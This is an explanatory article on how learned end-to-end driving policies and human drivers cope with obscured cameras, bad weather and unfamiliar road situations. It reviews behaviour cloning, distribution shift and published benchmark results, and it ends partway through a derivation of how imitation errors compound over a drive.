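# How Learned Driving Policies and Human Drivers Handle Blocked Views and Other Rare Conditions

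## What is a learned driving policy, and when is a situation outside its training?

A learned driving policy is a neural network, trained on data, that turns a car's sensor readings into a planned path or into steering and speed commands. Researchers have built such networks since the late 1980s, when a system called ALVINN steered from images of the road. In 2016 PilotNet, from the chip maker NVIDIA, steered a car on real roads after training on recordings of human drivers. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this history. Companies now sell such systems to ordinary drivers. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced the hand-written rules of earlier versions with a single network running from the cameras to the controls.

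A learned driving policy is trained mostly on ordinary driving. Whether it will cope with mud on a camera, or with a road unlike any in its training recordings, depends on its inputs, how it was trained, and how the situation differs from those recordings.

### Inputs, outputs and architecture

A driving policy can work from very few inputs. *Learning Situational Driving* (Ohn-Bar, Prakash and colleagues, 2020) describes a policy, trained in a simulator, that took one image from a front camera, the car's speed and a route command (left, right, straight or follow). It produced two numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for throttle or brake. Larger policies take in more. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of rare situations released by the robotaxi company Waymo. The dataset supplies images from eight cameras covering 360 degrees, ten times a second, along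 with a route command, the car's speed and acceleration, and its positions over the past four seconds. The policy has to output the car's path for the next five seconds as points a quarter of a second apart.

Most recent research policies output a path, which a separate controller can follow. Other software can first check whether the path would lead to a collision or leave the road, which is hard to check from a steering command alone.

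In a modular system, a perception module finds objects and lanes, a prediction module forecasts where other road users will go, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module carries it out. Engineers can test each module separately, but the planner cannot use information that the perception module has discarded. An end-to-end system is trained as a whole, from sensor input to driving output, so training uses errors in the final path to adjust every layer of the network. As Guan and colleagues stress, many end-to-end systems still build a map of lanes and occupied space along the way, but they learn to make that map useful for planning. Engineers find it harder to locate the cause of a failure in an end-to-end system, and *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) identifies this lack of interpretability as a major challenge. In either design, a neural network returns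 some output for any image of the right size, even a picture of mud.

### Learning by copying

The usual starting point for training is behaviour cloning: the policy learns to copy the recorded actions of an expert driver. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, give the objective that follows, here with the sum divided by the number of frames:

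$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi(o_i, c_i; \theta),\, a_i\big)$$

The index $i$ runs over the recorded frames, and $N$ is their number. In frame $i$, $o_i$ is the observation (a camera image and the car's speed), $c_i$ is the route command and $a_i$ is what the expert did at that moment. The policy is $\pi$, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters, the adjustable weights of the network. The loss $\ell$ measures the distance between the policy's action and the expert's. Codevilla and colleagues used the absolute difference, so if the expert steers 0.15 and the policy outputs 0.10, the steering part of that frame's loss is 0.05. The expression "arg min" picks the parameters that make the average loss smallest, and $\theta^*$ is the name for them. (Dividing by $N$ changes the size of the total but not which parameters win. *Scaling Vision-based End-to-End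 Driving with Multi-View Attention Learning* (2023) writes the same objective as an expected loss.)

The expert can also be a program. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, Codevilla and colleagues trained a policy to copy a program with direct access to the state of the simulated world. Rain and low sun could degrade the policy's camera image without affecting the expert. Guan and colleagues treat this mismatch as a general hazard, because a policy cannot reliably imitate decisions that depend on facts missing from its input.

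The objective does not measure collisions, and it weights every frame equally. A few simple behaviours make up most real driving, so they dominate the average, which is one reason cloned policies fail in unusual conditions. Developers therefore often add a second training phase. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe it as reinforcement learning, in which the policy trains on rare and dangerous cases, partly in simulation, and is rewarded for safety margins and smoothness rather than for resembling a human.

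### The training distribution and the long tail

The recorded frames are a sample from the training distribution, which describes how often each kind of observation occurs and which actions go with it. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in training and in use. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) give the example of a delivery drone that has to fly at night with a vision model trained on daytime images.

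An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is so unlike a model's training data that the training gives little assurance about the output. This definition is loose, and Sinha and colleagues say that no precise one is generally accepted. They add that a model can fail even when the conditions in use exactly match those in training, because some inputs are so rare that a finite set of recordings barely covers them.

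*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) proposes a stricter definition of a "corner case" as an observation, together with its correct label, whose probability under the training data is close to zero. This definition does not depend on how hard a human would find the situation. The paper mentions an earlier scheme that lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some commercial systems operate only in traffic jams. Under the paper's definition, fog stops being a corner case for a model once its training data include fog. Whether a muddy lens is out-of-distribution (OOD) therefore depends on what was in the training recordings.

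The long tail is the collection of situations that are each rare but together come up regularly. Xu and colleagues estimated its size by searching 6,391,012 miles of recent driving logs with automatic rules, which found 6,888 miles (0.1%) that met their criteria. Human reviewers kept about 30% of that, leaving roughly 0.03% of the original distance, or one mile in about 3,000. The figure depends on their criteria, which favour events on the road. Of the eleven categories, intersections, debris and pedestrians account for the largest share. No category name refers to a dirty or dazzled camera, although "spotlight" (scenes picked by hand) and "others" might contain some examples.

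### Impaired sensors, new scenes and unusual behaviour

A situation can be new to a driving policy in three ways. Mud or water on the glass, or low sun shining into the lens, may impair the sensor. The scene may be new, such as a road layout that no training drive contained or a sofa lying in the lane. Or another road user may behave unusually in an otherwise familiar scene, for example by reversing down a slip road.

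Existing taxonomies make similar distinctions. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) separates a sensor layer, a content layer and a temporal layer. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) ranks camera problems by how hard they are to detect, from stray pixel values (the easiest) to scenarios that only a sequence of images reveals. Fog doesn't fit neatly into any of these schemes. It is part of the environment, so it acts partly like a new scene, but it also hides distant objects, as a dirty lens might.

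Schmidt and colleagues write the recorded image as $x_O = S(x_T)$, where $x_T$ is the real scene and $S$ is the sensor. An unfamiliar animal on the road changes $x_T$, while mud on the sensor changes only $S$. Both can produce an image with almost no counterpart in the training data, so both can count as corner cases, but mud can also remove information about the scene from the image.

The picture shows the animal's size, shape and position, and a person looking at it could tell that the car should brake. The policy has not learned to link those pixels to braking, but suitable training examples could teach it to.

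Mud on a camera can hide so much that a road with a stopped lorry ahead and an open road produce the same image, and no policy that uses only that image can respond correctly to both. More training on muddy images could teach a sensible reaction to a blocked view, such as slowing down, but it could not show whether a lorry is there. Schmidt and colleagues use the term "observability" corner cases for situations where the current image lacks the necessary context, so the missing information has to come from earlier moments or from prior knowledge. Their example is driving slowly past parked cars because a child might step out. Their detection method processes one image at a time, and they leave the use of earlier frames to future work.

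A splash on the windscreen can block a car's forward camera even when the road ahead is ordinary. At 15 m/s (54 km/h) and ten images a second, the car moves 1.5 metres between frames, and a five-second path planned at constant speed reaches 75 metres ahead. If the policy uses a single front image, like the one that Ohn-Bar and colleagues trained, its only useful inputs during the splash are the speed and the route command. A policy that also uses earlier frames still has the last clear view, but that view goes out of date quickly. After two seconds, the car is 30 metres further on and any moving objects have changed position.

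### Missing knowledge and noise

Machine-learning researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, which *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) introduces. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data itself, and it would remain even for a model that had learned the statistics perfectly. For example, at a turn across oncoming traffic, one driver waits, another creeps forward and another goes, so the same kind of image is paired with several different recorded actions. Recording more driving will not remove this variation.

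The splash involves both kinds of uncertainty. If the training data contained no splashed windscreens, the uncertainty about how a good driver responds to one is epistemic, and recordings of splashes would reduce it. The uncertainty about whether a lorry is behind the water is noise relative to that single image, and more splashed images would not resolve it. But *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty, notes that measuring additional features can reduce the noise, so it is not strictly irreducible. Here, those features could come from a second camera or from the frame just before the water hit.

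The definition of epistemic uncertainty has to specify *relevant* data, because collecting more data of the wrong kind may not reduce it. Young (2026) proves this with a toy problem in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. All the training examples come from place A, where the labels are fair coin flips. The question is about place B, where a hidden bit that has no influence at A decides the label. However many examples one collects at A, the uncertainty about B stays at exactly one bit, and a single example from B removes it. If examples from B make up a small fraction $\eta$ of the data, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $1/\eta$. A fleet that records only through clean glass is in a somewhat similar position with respect to splashes, though the analogy is imperfect because a half-covered image still has a lot in common with a clean one.

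### Tests and responsibility

How well a policy appears to cope depends on the test. An open-loop test feeds it recorded images and compares its output with what the recorded driver did, so its output doesn't affect the images it sees next. If the policy steers slightly left while a splash covers the camera, the next recorded frame still comes from the middle of the lane, and the error never builds up. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what it sees next, and the same error can put the car on the wrong side of the road. The NoCrash benchmark of Codevilla and colleagues is a closed-loop test in which a simulated car must reach its goal within a time limit, and any collision above a set magnitude ends the attempt as a failure.

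Open-loop scores can badly misrepresent how well a policy handles blocked cameras. Xu and colleagues cite studies of nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, in which extrapolating the car's past motion scored well without any camera images. A policy that relied on the same shortcut would look robust to mud on the camera because its score hardly depended on the images. Closed-loop simulation avoids this problem, but its images differ from real ones.

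Responsibility depends on the product as well as the policy. In supervised driver assistance, the car may steer, brake and choose lanes for a whole journey, but the driver has to watch the road and take over at once if something goes wrong. A driverless service (Level 4 on the industry's automation scale) operates within a defined area and set of conditions, and its passengers have no such duty. Nebot and Berrio Perez contrast Tesla's supervised system with the Level 4 service that Waymo opened in Austin, Texas, in March 2025, which uses cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging). Tesla began a robotaxi pilot there in June 2025 using only cameras, at first with a safety driver in the passenger seat. When the splash hits a supervised car, the driver may still have a clear view through the rest of the windscreen. A driverless car has to deal with it alone, and if it cannot continue safely, it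 must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state.

### The comparison with human drivers

Researchers often motivate work on these problems by citing how well people drive. Ohn-Bar and colleagues credit human drivers with "a remarkable ability to drive in diverse visual conditions and situations", such as when manoeuvring in rain with limited visibility and no lane markings. They attribute this ability to several strategies that drivers choose between or combine. For instance, when the lane markings disappear, a driver slows down and follows other cues in the scene. They found that the learned policies of the time struggled across such varied settings.

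The paper's experiments tested only learned policies, and its account of human drivers relies on earlier literature on situation awareness and driver modelling. The policies learned to drive in one simulated town in four kinds of weather and were tested in another town. One version completed 98% of navigation routes without traffic when the test included two mild kinds of weather absent from training. Across ten unseen kinds of weather, some severe, the same version completed 78.8%, and in some of the ten it completed none. That average may not describe any one kind of weather well, since near-perfect driving in eight kinds and total failure in two would also produce it.

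Later authors disagree about how far the contrast still holds. Tang, You and colleagues (2026) argue in *HERMES* that end-to-end models recognise patterns well but lack the common-sense reasoning to deal with rare cases outside their training. Nebot and Berrio Perez are more optimistic. They report that models trained on millions of hours of fleet driving respond appropriately to construction zones, emergency vehicles and bad weather without explicit programming, though they offer no controlled comparison with people. They also doubt that humans are a dependable standard, because drivers can respond inconsistently to unusual situations, and a policy that copies them learns from that inconsistency.

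## How much do mud, glare, fog and other changes degrade what a car sees and how it drives?

A camera pixel records how much light reaches it. Mud, glare and fog all interfere with that measurement, but they differ in how much information about the road remains in the image.

### Effects on the image

Cameras mounted outside a car get dirty easily. According to the lens-soiling paper *Let's Get Dirty* (2019), the dirt is usually mud or water splashed up by tyres, or dust carried by the wind. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) notes that soiling can be opaque or transparent, and that the car-parts supplier Valeo has built a dataset with examples of both. Opaque soiling, such as dried mud, blocks the light from part of the scene, so the pixels behind it record only mud. A water drop lets light through but bends it, so the pixels behind it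 show a smeared or displaced view of the road.

A small spot of dirt can block much of a camera's view because it sits so close to the lens. A spot of mud 5 millimetres wide, on glass 10 millimetres in front of a camera, covers about 28 degrees of the view (treating the camera as a pinhole). The same spot on a windscreen 60 centimetres from a driver's eyes covers about half a degree.

Low sun causes two problems, saturation and lens flare. A pixel saturates when it receives more light than it can measure. In an ordinary 8-bit image, brightness runs from 0 to 255, and anything brighter is also recorded as 255. Lens flare is light that bounces inside the lens and lands on the wrong parts of the image. Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 180 and the wall behind it 90. If flare adds 60 to both, they become 240 and 150, and the outline of the coat is still visible. If flare adds 200,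 both saturate at 255 and the outline disappears. A shorter exposure can prevent this, but it makes the shaded parts of the road darker in the image.

Fog scatters light, which weakens the light from distant objects and adds a grey-white glow of its own. The standard model is

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1 - t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

where $I$ is the brightness that the camera records, $J$ is the brightness it would record in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, and $d$ is the distance to the object in metres. The coefficient $\beta$ describes how thick the fog is, and $t$ is the fraction of the object's light that gets through.

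In fog with $\beta = 0.03$ per metre and $A = 200$, an object 50 metres away has $t = e^{-1.5}$, or about 0.22. At that distance, the camera records a dark car with $J = 40$ as about 164 and the lighter road surface behind it, with $J = 120$, as about 182, so the difference between them shrinks from 80 levels to 18. At 10 metres the difference would be 59 levels, and at 100 metres only 4, which is easily lost in the sensor's noise. A five-second path at 15 m/s ends 75 metres ahead, where the difference would be about 8 levels.

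Software can in principle undo the fog by solving the equation for $J$, but this means dividing by $t$, which multiplies any noise in the image by about 4.5 at 50 metres. Fog therefore removes more information as distance increases, while opaque mud removes all information within the patch it covers, whatever the distance.

### Effects on lidar and radar

A lidar supplies its own light, so it works at night, but fog weakens each pulse on the way to an object and back. If the fog in the example weakens the pulse at the same rate as visible light, only about 5% survives the 100-metre round trip to an object 50 metres away. Droplets close to the car also reflect part of the pulse and create false points. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) simulates both effects. Its software keeps a lidar point at distance $d$ with probability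 $e^{-\alpha d}$, where $\alpha$ sets the severity, and adds false points near the car. The test suite also includes strong sunlight, which adds background noise to lidar data. Mud on a lidar's cover can hide a wedge of the scene.

Radar is the sensor least affected by most of these conditions. Automotive radar waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so fog barely weakens them. Glare and darkness don't affect radar. Heavy rain can make its readings noisier, and wet snow, ice or mud on its cover can block it. Radar also gives a much coarser picture than a camera and can't detect the colour of a traffic light, so it can't simply replace one.

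### Losses in perception

Researchers usually measure the effect on perception by adding artificial damage to recorded images, because a car can't easily record the same moment through both a clean lens and a dirty one. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptor*, did this for nuScenes, a dataset recorded with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. Their version, Occluded nuScenes, has four kinds of camera damage, including dirt, scratches and translucent soiling. They simulate dirt by dividing the image into a 10 × 10 grid and scattering patches of varying size and rotation over it, with stronger patches in bright areas. They add scratches by overlaying photographs of scratched surfaces, and translucent soiling by blurring regions marked out by patterns from a real soiling dataset.

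Their fourth kind, water blur, uses an equation much like the fog model:

$$I' = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{I} + \alpha\, O$$

Here $\tilde{I}$ is a smeared copy of the original image, $O$ is a layer of droplets, and $\alpha$ is the opacity of that layer, set to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Unlike $t$ in the fog model, $\alpha$ doesn't depend on an object's distance. If $\alpha$ were 1, the layer would hide the road completely, as thick mud does.

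They first measured how much the images had changed, using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for images that share no structure. Dirt lowered it by 0.43, 0.73 and 0.88 at the three severity levels, and water blur by 0.28, 0.29 and 0.45. Scratches lowered it by 0.34 on average, and the translucent soiling by only 0.07.

They then ran three existing perception models on the damaged data. SimpleBEV marks the area that vehicles occupy on an overhead map, and its score for overlap with the true area fell 28%, from 47.4 to 34.3. The score for BEVCar, which draws the road layout, fell 15%, from 70.9 to 60.1. BEVFusion detects objects using cameras and lidar together. Its mean average precision, which drops with both missed objects and false alarms, fell 14%, from 56.6 to 48.6.

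These losses are smaller than the damage to the images might suggest. But Kumar and colleagues give only one average per model, so heavy dirt could be much worse than that average and faint haze almost harmless. The models also do different tasks, so the figures don't show which design is the most robust. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic damage only approximates what happens to a real sensor.

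Some tests also measure the planned path. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) presents BridgeAD, an end-to-end policy that uses earlier frames, and tests it open-loop on nuScenes with some or all of the camera images missing. With all six cameras working, the planned path deviated from the recorded one by 0.59 metres on average. The deviation rose to 0.68 metres with only the front camera and to 2.76 metres with all images blank. The planned path's collision rate rose from 0.09% to 0.22% and then to 1.83%.

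So this policy does use its images, unlike planners that can score well on nuScenes by simply extrapolating the car's motion. Still, a planner with no view at all "collided" in fewer than one case in fifty. That low rate reflects the test more than the planner, because most of the recorded drives are uneventful and a car that carries on as before for a few seconds rarely hits anything.

Lambertenghi and colleagues ran a broader set of offline tests, applying 72 kinds of camera and lidar damage to a 128-second recording. For the camera, they measured how much each kind changed an end-to-end network's steering command. The average change was small for most kinds, but nearly every kind caused a steering error of more than a sixth of a turn of the wheel in at least one frame, and 17 caused an error of more than half a turn.

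In simulated fog, a conventional detector using lidar data still found 77% of the objects detected in the clean data on average, and 52% at worst. In strong sunlight it found 79% on average and 66% at worst, and in rain 91% on average and 87% at worst.

### Driving with a dirty or dazzled camera

Closed-loop tests can show whether such errors matter, but few have used a camera that was dirty or facing glare. *Learning Stability Attention in Vision-based End-to-end Driving Policies* (2023), an early example, describes trials of end-to-end policies on a full-size car at different times of day, with a person taking over whenever the car left the road. Most interventions came in trials between about 3 and 4 pm, when the sun was most likely to shine straight into the camera. Failures clustered at one sharp turn, where snow beside the road reflected more light into the lens. When the camera faced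 the sun, the steering jittered from side to side, and one of the policies tended to overshoot the centre of the lane.

*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested driving with damaged sensors in the CARLA simulator, on 36 routes that average 1.5 kilometres. Each route had one of eight camera faults, including mud, flare, blackout, low light and motion blur, for the whole drive. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor, which starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction.

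With a faulty camera, a camera-only policy kept driving and completed 73% of the route on average, but it committed so many infractions that its driving score was 18.4 out of 100. TransFuser, a policy that combines a camera and a lidar, scored 32.1 with a faulty camera, 36.4 with a faulty lidar and 24.5 with both. The difference between 32.1 and 36.4 is well within the variation between runs. Tao and colleagues' own policy, which learns to give damaged regions less weight, scored 42.6 with a faulty camera.

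These figures rank the designs but don't show how far the mud lowered their scores, because the comparison pools all eight camera faults and includes no run with clean sensors. Even good policies can score far below 100 on long simulated routes, so some of the shortfall would probably remain with a clean lens.

The most direct evidence comes from a real-car test by Lambertenghi and colleagues, who fitted a Volkswagen Passat with a small steering network modelled on DAVE-2, a 2016 design from the same NVIDIA work as PilotNet. They trained it on about 292,000 images from 150 drives along one 450-metre public street with three bends, parked cars and no lane markings. They trained a second version on both these images and artificially damaged copies of them. Months later, they drove the same street again, with three runs each in real windscreen mud, raindrops, sun glare and wet conditions.

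| Condition | Original network: runs finished | Where its failed runs ended | Version trained on damaged images: runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 42% and 62% of the route | 3 of 3 |
| Mud | 0 of 3 | 43% to 60% | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 35% to 61% | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 13%, 14% and 67% | 3 of 3 |

The original network failed in all nine runs with mud, sun glare or raindrops. All three glare runs ended in collisions, and the mud and raindrop runs ended in a mix of collisions and oversteering. Three runs per condition is very few, but a difference between zero out of nine and nine out of nine is unlikely to be luck.

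The second network drove successfully in the same conditions with the same camera, so the mud and glare can't have hidden everything it needed. The original network therefore failed largely because it lacked relevant training, not because the images lacked information. Both networks had trained on this street, though, and knowing where it bends may have helped the second one compensate for what the mud and glare did hide. It couldn't have relied on memory alone, because the parked cars had moved since training.

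Applying this result to commercial cars is a big step. The network was small, and the authors describe it as predicting only steering, so it couldn't slow down, which is the first thing many people would do. The car drove slowly on a quiet street. No comparable published test appears to exist for the large multi-camera policies in commercial cars.

The same team also added artificial damage to the live camera images while the original network drove, starting at the highest of five severity levels and working down until the car succeeded. With sun glare, the car failed at levels 5, 4 and 3, usually about halfway along the route, and completed the route at level 2. Splatter made the steering so erratic at levels 5 and 4 that the runs couldn't properly start. The fog effect took about 288 milliseconds per image, but only 33 were available, so there is no driving result for camera fog.

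The network handled artificial raindrops without trouble even at the highest level, although it failed every time with real ones. The tests with artificial damage used a shorter part of the street, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest caution about artificial rain.

A perturbation's average steering error on recorded images only roughly predicted its failure rate on the road. The rank correlation between the two was 0.56, where 1 would mean identical rankings. None of the five perturbations with the largest steering errors was among the five with the highest failure rates. One filter that barely changed the steering on recorded images led to a collision 96% of the way through the route, while another perturbation with more than six times its average error caused no failures.

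The lidar tests, which used a conventional modular system, were even less predictable. The car collided at all three levels of simulated fog. It also failed at all three levels of simulated rain, although the detector had kept 91% of its objects on average in offline tests. Yet randomly thinning out the lidar points, which left the detector with only 74% of its objects, caused no failure. Some vehicles briefly vanished from the detector's output and then reappeared, which an average detection rate would not show. The researchers suspect that these gaps were enough to disrupt the planner.

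### Night, rain, seasons and cities

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, studied broader changes in the driving environment. They describe each environment by five factors:

- the scene (rural or urban)
- the season
- the weather (dry, rain or snow)
- the time (day or night)
- the other road users (cars or animals)

The policies were trained in one environment and tested in others that differed in one, two or three factors. The tests were closed-loop and used VISTA, a simulator that turns recordings of real drives into new camera views as the simulated car moves. The results concern unfamiliar scenes and lighting rather than blocked cameras, because none of the factors was mud, glare or fog.

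Each test episode lasts 200 steps at 30 steps a second, or just under seven seconds, and the policy succeeds if it finishes without a failure such as leaving the road. The main comparison uses policies trained on recordings of rural roads with cars, in dry summer daylight. Some policies learned everything from those recordings, while others used pretrained features, image representations from a model already trained on large general data. The table gives success rates in percent.

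| Policy | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Mean | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 | 40.4 | about 7 ms |
| Vision transformer | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 | 57.2 | 17 ms |
| Vision transformer, 16 frames | 60.5 | 46.3 | 36.9 | 49.2 | 17 ms |
| Transformer with DINO features | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85.3 | 84.0 | about 40 ms |
| Transformer with CLIP features | 86.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 | 86.4 | about 67 ms |
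| Transformer with BLIP-2 features | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 | 88.5 | about 2,355 ms |

A convolutional network scans the image with small filters, while a vision transformer divides it into patches and learns how they relate. Both succeeded in every episode in their training environment. A single change to that environment reduced the convolutional network's success rate by 59 points and the transformer's by 37, and further changes reduced them much less.

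Pretrained features made the largest difference, but they take time to compute. A real car at 15 m/s would travel 35 metres before the BLIP-2 version produced one decision. Failures would also add up over a longer drive. If each seven-second episode had an independent 88.5% chance of success, the chance of completing ten in a row, a little over a minute of driving, would be about 29%.

The 16-frame transformer did worse than the single-frame one, but it was a weaker driver to begin with, scoring only 61% in its own training environment. Its score barely fell with one change, and the losses came with the second and third. Mallak and Maalouf conclude that simply adding frames isn't enough and that temporal information needs a more careful design. Their experiment provides little evidence on whether making good use of recent frames would help, particularly behind a muddy lens, where an earlier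 frame may contain the only clear view.

When only one factor changed, average performance across models fell by about 31% from rural to urban roads and by about the same amount from day to night. Replacing cars with animals lowered it by about 10%, and moderate rain by about 7%. Going from summer to autumn lowered it by just under 10%, but going from autumn to spring lowered it by 85%. A shortage of data may partly explain the 85% drop, because the only autumn-trained policy whose training set the paper describes learned from a single recorded drive.

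The effect of two changes together wasn't the sum of their separate effects. Moving to the city and to night together reduced performance by about 29%, slightly less than either change alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may restore useful edges in the image. Going from spring to summer and from day to night together reduced performance by 81%.

Differences between the roads used in the tests may also explain these odd combinations. The BLIP-2 policy succeeded in 60.6% of episodes on urban roads in dry daylight, but in 80.7% on urban roads in rain and 84.8% on urban roads at night. Rain and darkness are unlikely to make a city easier to drive in. VISTA builds its scenes from recordings, so the rainy and night-time tests may have used easier stretches of road. If so, some of the effect attributed to weather or lighting comes from the road itself.

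The averages in the table are also based on few environments. For the BLIP-2 policy, the detailed results cover five environments with one change, seven with two changes and only three with three changes. The apparent recovery from two changes to three depends on which environments are in each group. One of the environments with three changes is a snowy rural road with animals, where the policy succeeded 98.7% of the time.

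Mallak and Maalouf also varied the training data, using five recorded drives for each condition. In unfamiliar environments, transformers trained on rural summer roads averaged 52.4%, those trained on winter roads with snow 50.9%, and those trained on spring roads 45.4%. The winter policy did best after a single change, at 98%, but fell to 49% after two.

They credit extra data with a gain of 11.8 points, from 45.4% with five spring drives to 57.2% with fourteen summer drives. Five summer drives already gave 52.4%, so the gain from adding drives in the same season is 4.8 points. Adding night-time drives to the BLIP-2 policy's training raised its success on urban roads in dry daylight from 60.6% to 70.1%, but lowered it in the original environment from 100% to 98.3%.

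### Unfamiliar obstacles in clear weather

A policy can also fail when its camera is clean. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA that measures how policies handle situations that are new to them. It has 100 pairs of routes, which average about 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA situation and the other an unfamiliar version of it. For example, an animal crosses the road where a pedestrian normally would. The difference between the two scores is therefore mostly due to that change. This avoids the differences between roads that may affect the VISTA results.

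The 17 types of situation fall into four groups. The first needs no reaction, such as when a traffic cone is in the next lane. The second requires the car to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and the third requires it to brake for one. The fourth requires behaviour that is rare in CARLA's training data, such as stopping and waiting when the whole road is blocked.

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models. All seven did worse on unfamiliar routes, with success rates falling by an average of 22.8% relative to familiar ones. The success rate of SimLingo, a vision-language model with one front camera, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%. TransFuser++, which has a lidar as well as a camera, fell from 78.5% to 61.1%. A rule-based program with full access to the simulator's data succeeded on 97.0% of the familiar routes and 95.3% of the unfamiliar ones, so the new situations were solvable.

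PlanT 2.0's results are the clearest sign that perception isn't the only problem. This learned planner gets the exact position of every object from the simulator, not from a camera. Its success rate still fell from 85.0% to 58.0%, the largest relative drop of the seven. It often failed to stop when lorries, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road. In one such case, TransFuser++ correctly detected the vehicle in front of it but planned to continue at full speed, and it hit the vehicle.

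In the most extreme test, a large wall blocked the road, usually with a life-size picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest models drove the matching familiar routes almost perfectly but scored zero on the routes with the wall. The printed road might look real in a camera image, but TransFuser++ also had a lidar, which measures the wall as a solid surface whatever is printed on it.

Newer models have improved on these scores but still do worse on unfamiliar routes. *AutoAgent0* (2026) reports that a camera-only model called BevAD succeeded on 83.3% of the familiar routes and 68.7% of the unfamiliar ones, a relative drop of about 18%.

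### Waymo's recordings of rare situations

Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset contains real driving situations, unlike Fail2Drive's artificial ones. Xu and colleagues selected 4,021 segments, about 12 hours of driving, but these recordings only allow open-loop tests of policies.

Their main measure, the Rater Feedback Score, depends on how well a policy's path agrees with the preferences of human raters, as *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains. Comparing the policy's path with the recorded driver's works badly in unusual situations, where there may be several good options. If the driver passed some debris on the left, a policy that passes it safely on the right would score poorly on that comparison.

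This makes the score a better measure of judgement at a single moment, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a dirty camera. That would take a second copy of each segment with the same scene but a damaged image, as Kumar and colleagues did with nuScenes. Even then, Lambertenghi and colleagues' experiments found only a weak match between offline errors and real failures, which suggests that a good score on damaged recordings would be limited evidence that a car could drive safely with mud on its camera.

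## Why do policies trained on ordinary driving fail in unusual conditions?

Lambertenghi and colleagues' street tests suggest that a policy can fail in mud or glare largely because it lacks relevant training. Ordinary recordings do contain a few bad views, and a policy that uses several frames often has a clear view from a moment earlier. Because of how behaviour cloning works, both help less than one might expect.

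### Rare frames barely change the average loss

Behaviour cloning minimises the average loss over all the recorded frames. Suppose that a policy's usual loss on a frame is $L$, that one frame in 100,000 shows a degraded view, and that the loss on those frames is 1,000 times the usual size. The average is then

$$0.99999 \times L + 0.00001 \times 1000L \approx 1.01L,$$

which is only about 1% higher than if the policy handled degraded frames as well as any others. At ten frames a second, this rate corresponds to a two-second splash every 56 hours of driving.

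Steering commands run from −1 to 1, so two commands can differ by at most 2. If the usual error is 0.002, an error 1,000 times larger means steering fully left when the expert steered fully right, which would be disastrous on the road. Yet removing that error would lower the average loss by only about as much as a 1% improvement in ordinary steering. Training may therefore never correct it if the network has limited capacity or the run stops early.

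Averaging the loss also makes the problem hard to detect in testing. An engineer who sees a 1% difference between two policies' average losses can't tell whether the worse policy steers slightly less smoothly everywhere or makes serious errors in mud.

Collecting more hours of the same kind of driving doesn't change this proportion. Ten times as many hours contain ten times as many splashes, which gives the network more examples to learn from, but splashes still add only 1% to the average.

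### Small errors compound

A policy's actions affect what it sees next. If it drifts 20 centimetres to the left, the next image shows the road from a position that the expert rarely occupied, so the next action is less reliable. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that total error under behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the length of the drive.

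Suppose a drive has $T$ steps, and each step gets a penalty between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the car is out of its lane and 0 if it isn't. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the chance that the policy's action at step $t$ differs from the expert's when the car is where the expert would have taken it. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average of these chances over the drive, so their sum is $T\varepsilon$.

Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so the car is still in a familiar state. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, the training gives no assurance at all, and each of the remaining $T-t+1$ steps (counting step $t$ itself) could cost 1 more than it would have cost the expert. The expected extra cost over the whole drive is therefore at most

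$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon.$$

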